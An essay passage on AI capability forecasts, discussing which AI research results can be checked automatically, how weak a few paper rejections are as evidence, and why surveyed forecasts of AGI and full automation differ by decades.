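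The reply is most convincing where results can be tested easily and reliably. If the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis holds up, mathematicians can build on it without deciding whether Claude understood it. The same is true of breaking codes, since a stolen password works whether or not the thief understands number theory. Zvi reports that in late 2026 the American government and companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist even quantum computers. He presents this as a warning that AI will gain abilities people didn't anticipate, though he was still waiting for the details to become clear.

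Research without such a test is different. Suppose AI agents do all the engineering for two papers, and experts in the field reject both.

Two rejections would be weak evidence. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepts roughly a quarter of submitted papers, so if the experts were as strict as its reviewers, two papers of average human quality would both be rejected 56% of the time (0.75²). Fifty rejections in a row would be hard to dismiss, because fifty papers of that quality would all be rejected less than one time in a million. A critic would expect agents to fail this way, since they can run code until it works but have no comparable check on whether a finding is worth having.

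Proponents of an intelligence explosion can answer that tests exist for much of AI research, which may be enough to speed it up. But a superintelligence would also have to do well in fields where people disagree for years about whether an answer is any good. A system that doesn't understand such a field could still do great harm in it if people trusted it because of its record on problems that a computer can check.

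### How far the forecasts diverge

Published forecasts of when machines will outperform human workers differ by decades, even within one survey. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers' combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was instead about the full automation of every occupation, their answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions are nearly equivalent, so much of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

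Hassabis's AGI forecast of 2028 or 2029 is almost twenty years earlier than 2047. According to Patel, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. A system could meet Hassabis's definition of AGI and still do some tasks worse than human workers, or at greater cost.

Medians also don't show how much people's probabilities overlap. Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel, who expected the two to argue, was surprised by how much they agreed on, including that either probability is high enough to need a plan. The disagreements he lists, over how likely an explosion is and how well powerful AI systems would treat people, are not about what intelligence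 is.

A survey of 475 AI researchers by AAAI, a scientific society for the field, bears more directly on the question. Voss reports that in March 2025, 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. This shows that doubts about the sufficiency reading were common among specialists, at least before the models of 2026. But this opinion about a method doesn't imply a date for AGI, because someone in the 76% might expect a better method next year.

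Neither survey shows that ideas about intelligence cause the differences between forecasts. Chollet has changed his forecast without changing his view of intelligence, and Hassabis expects AGI within three years while listing what is still missing. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people what they think intelligence consists of and when they expect particular achievements, such as a robot that learns an unfamiliar trade in a month. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show which belief caused the other, because a person who already expects AGI soon may choose a definition that current systems nearly meet.
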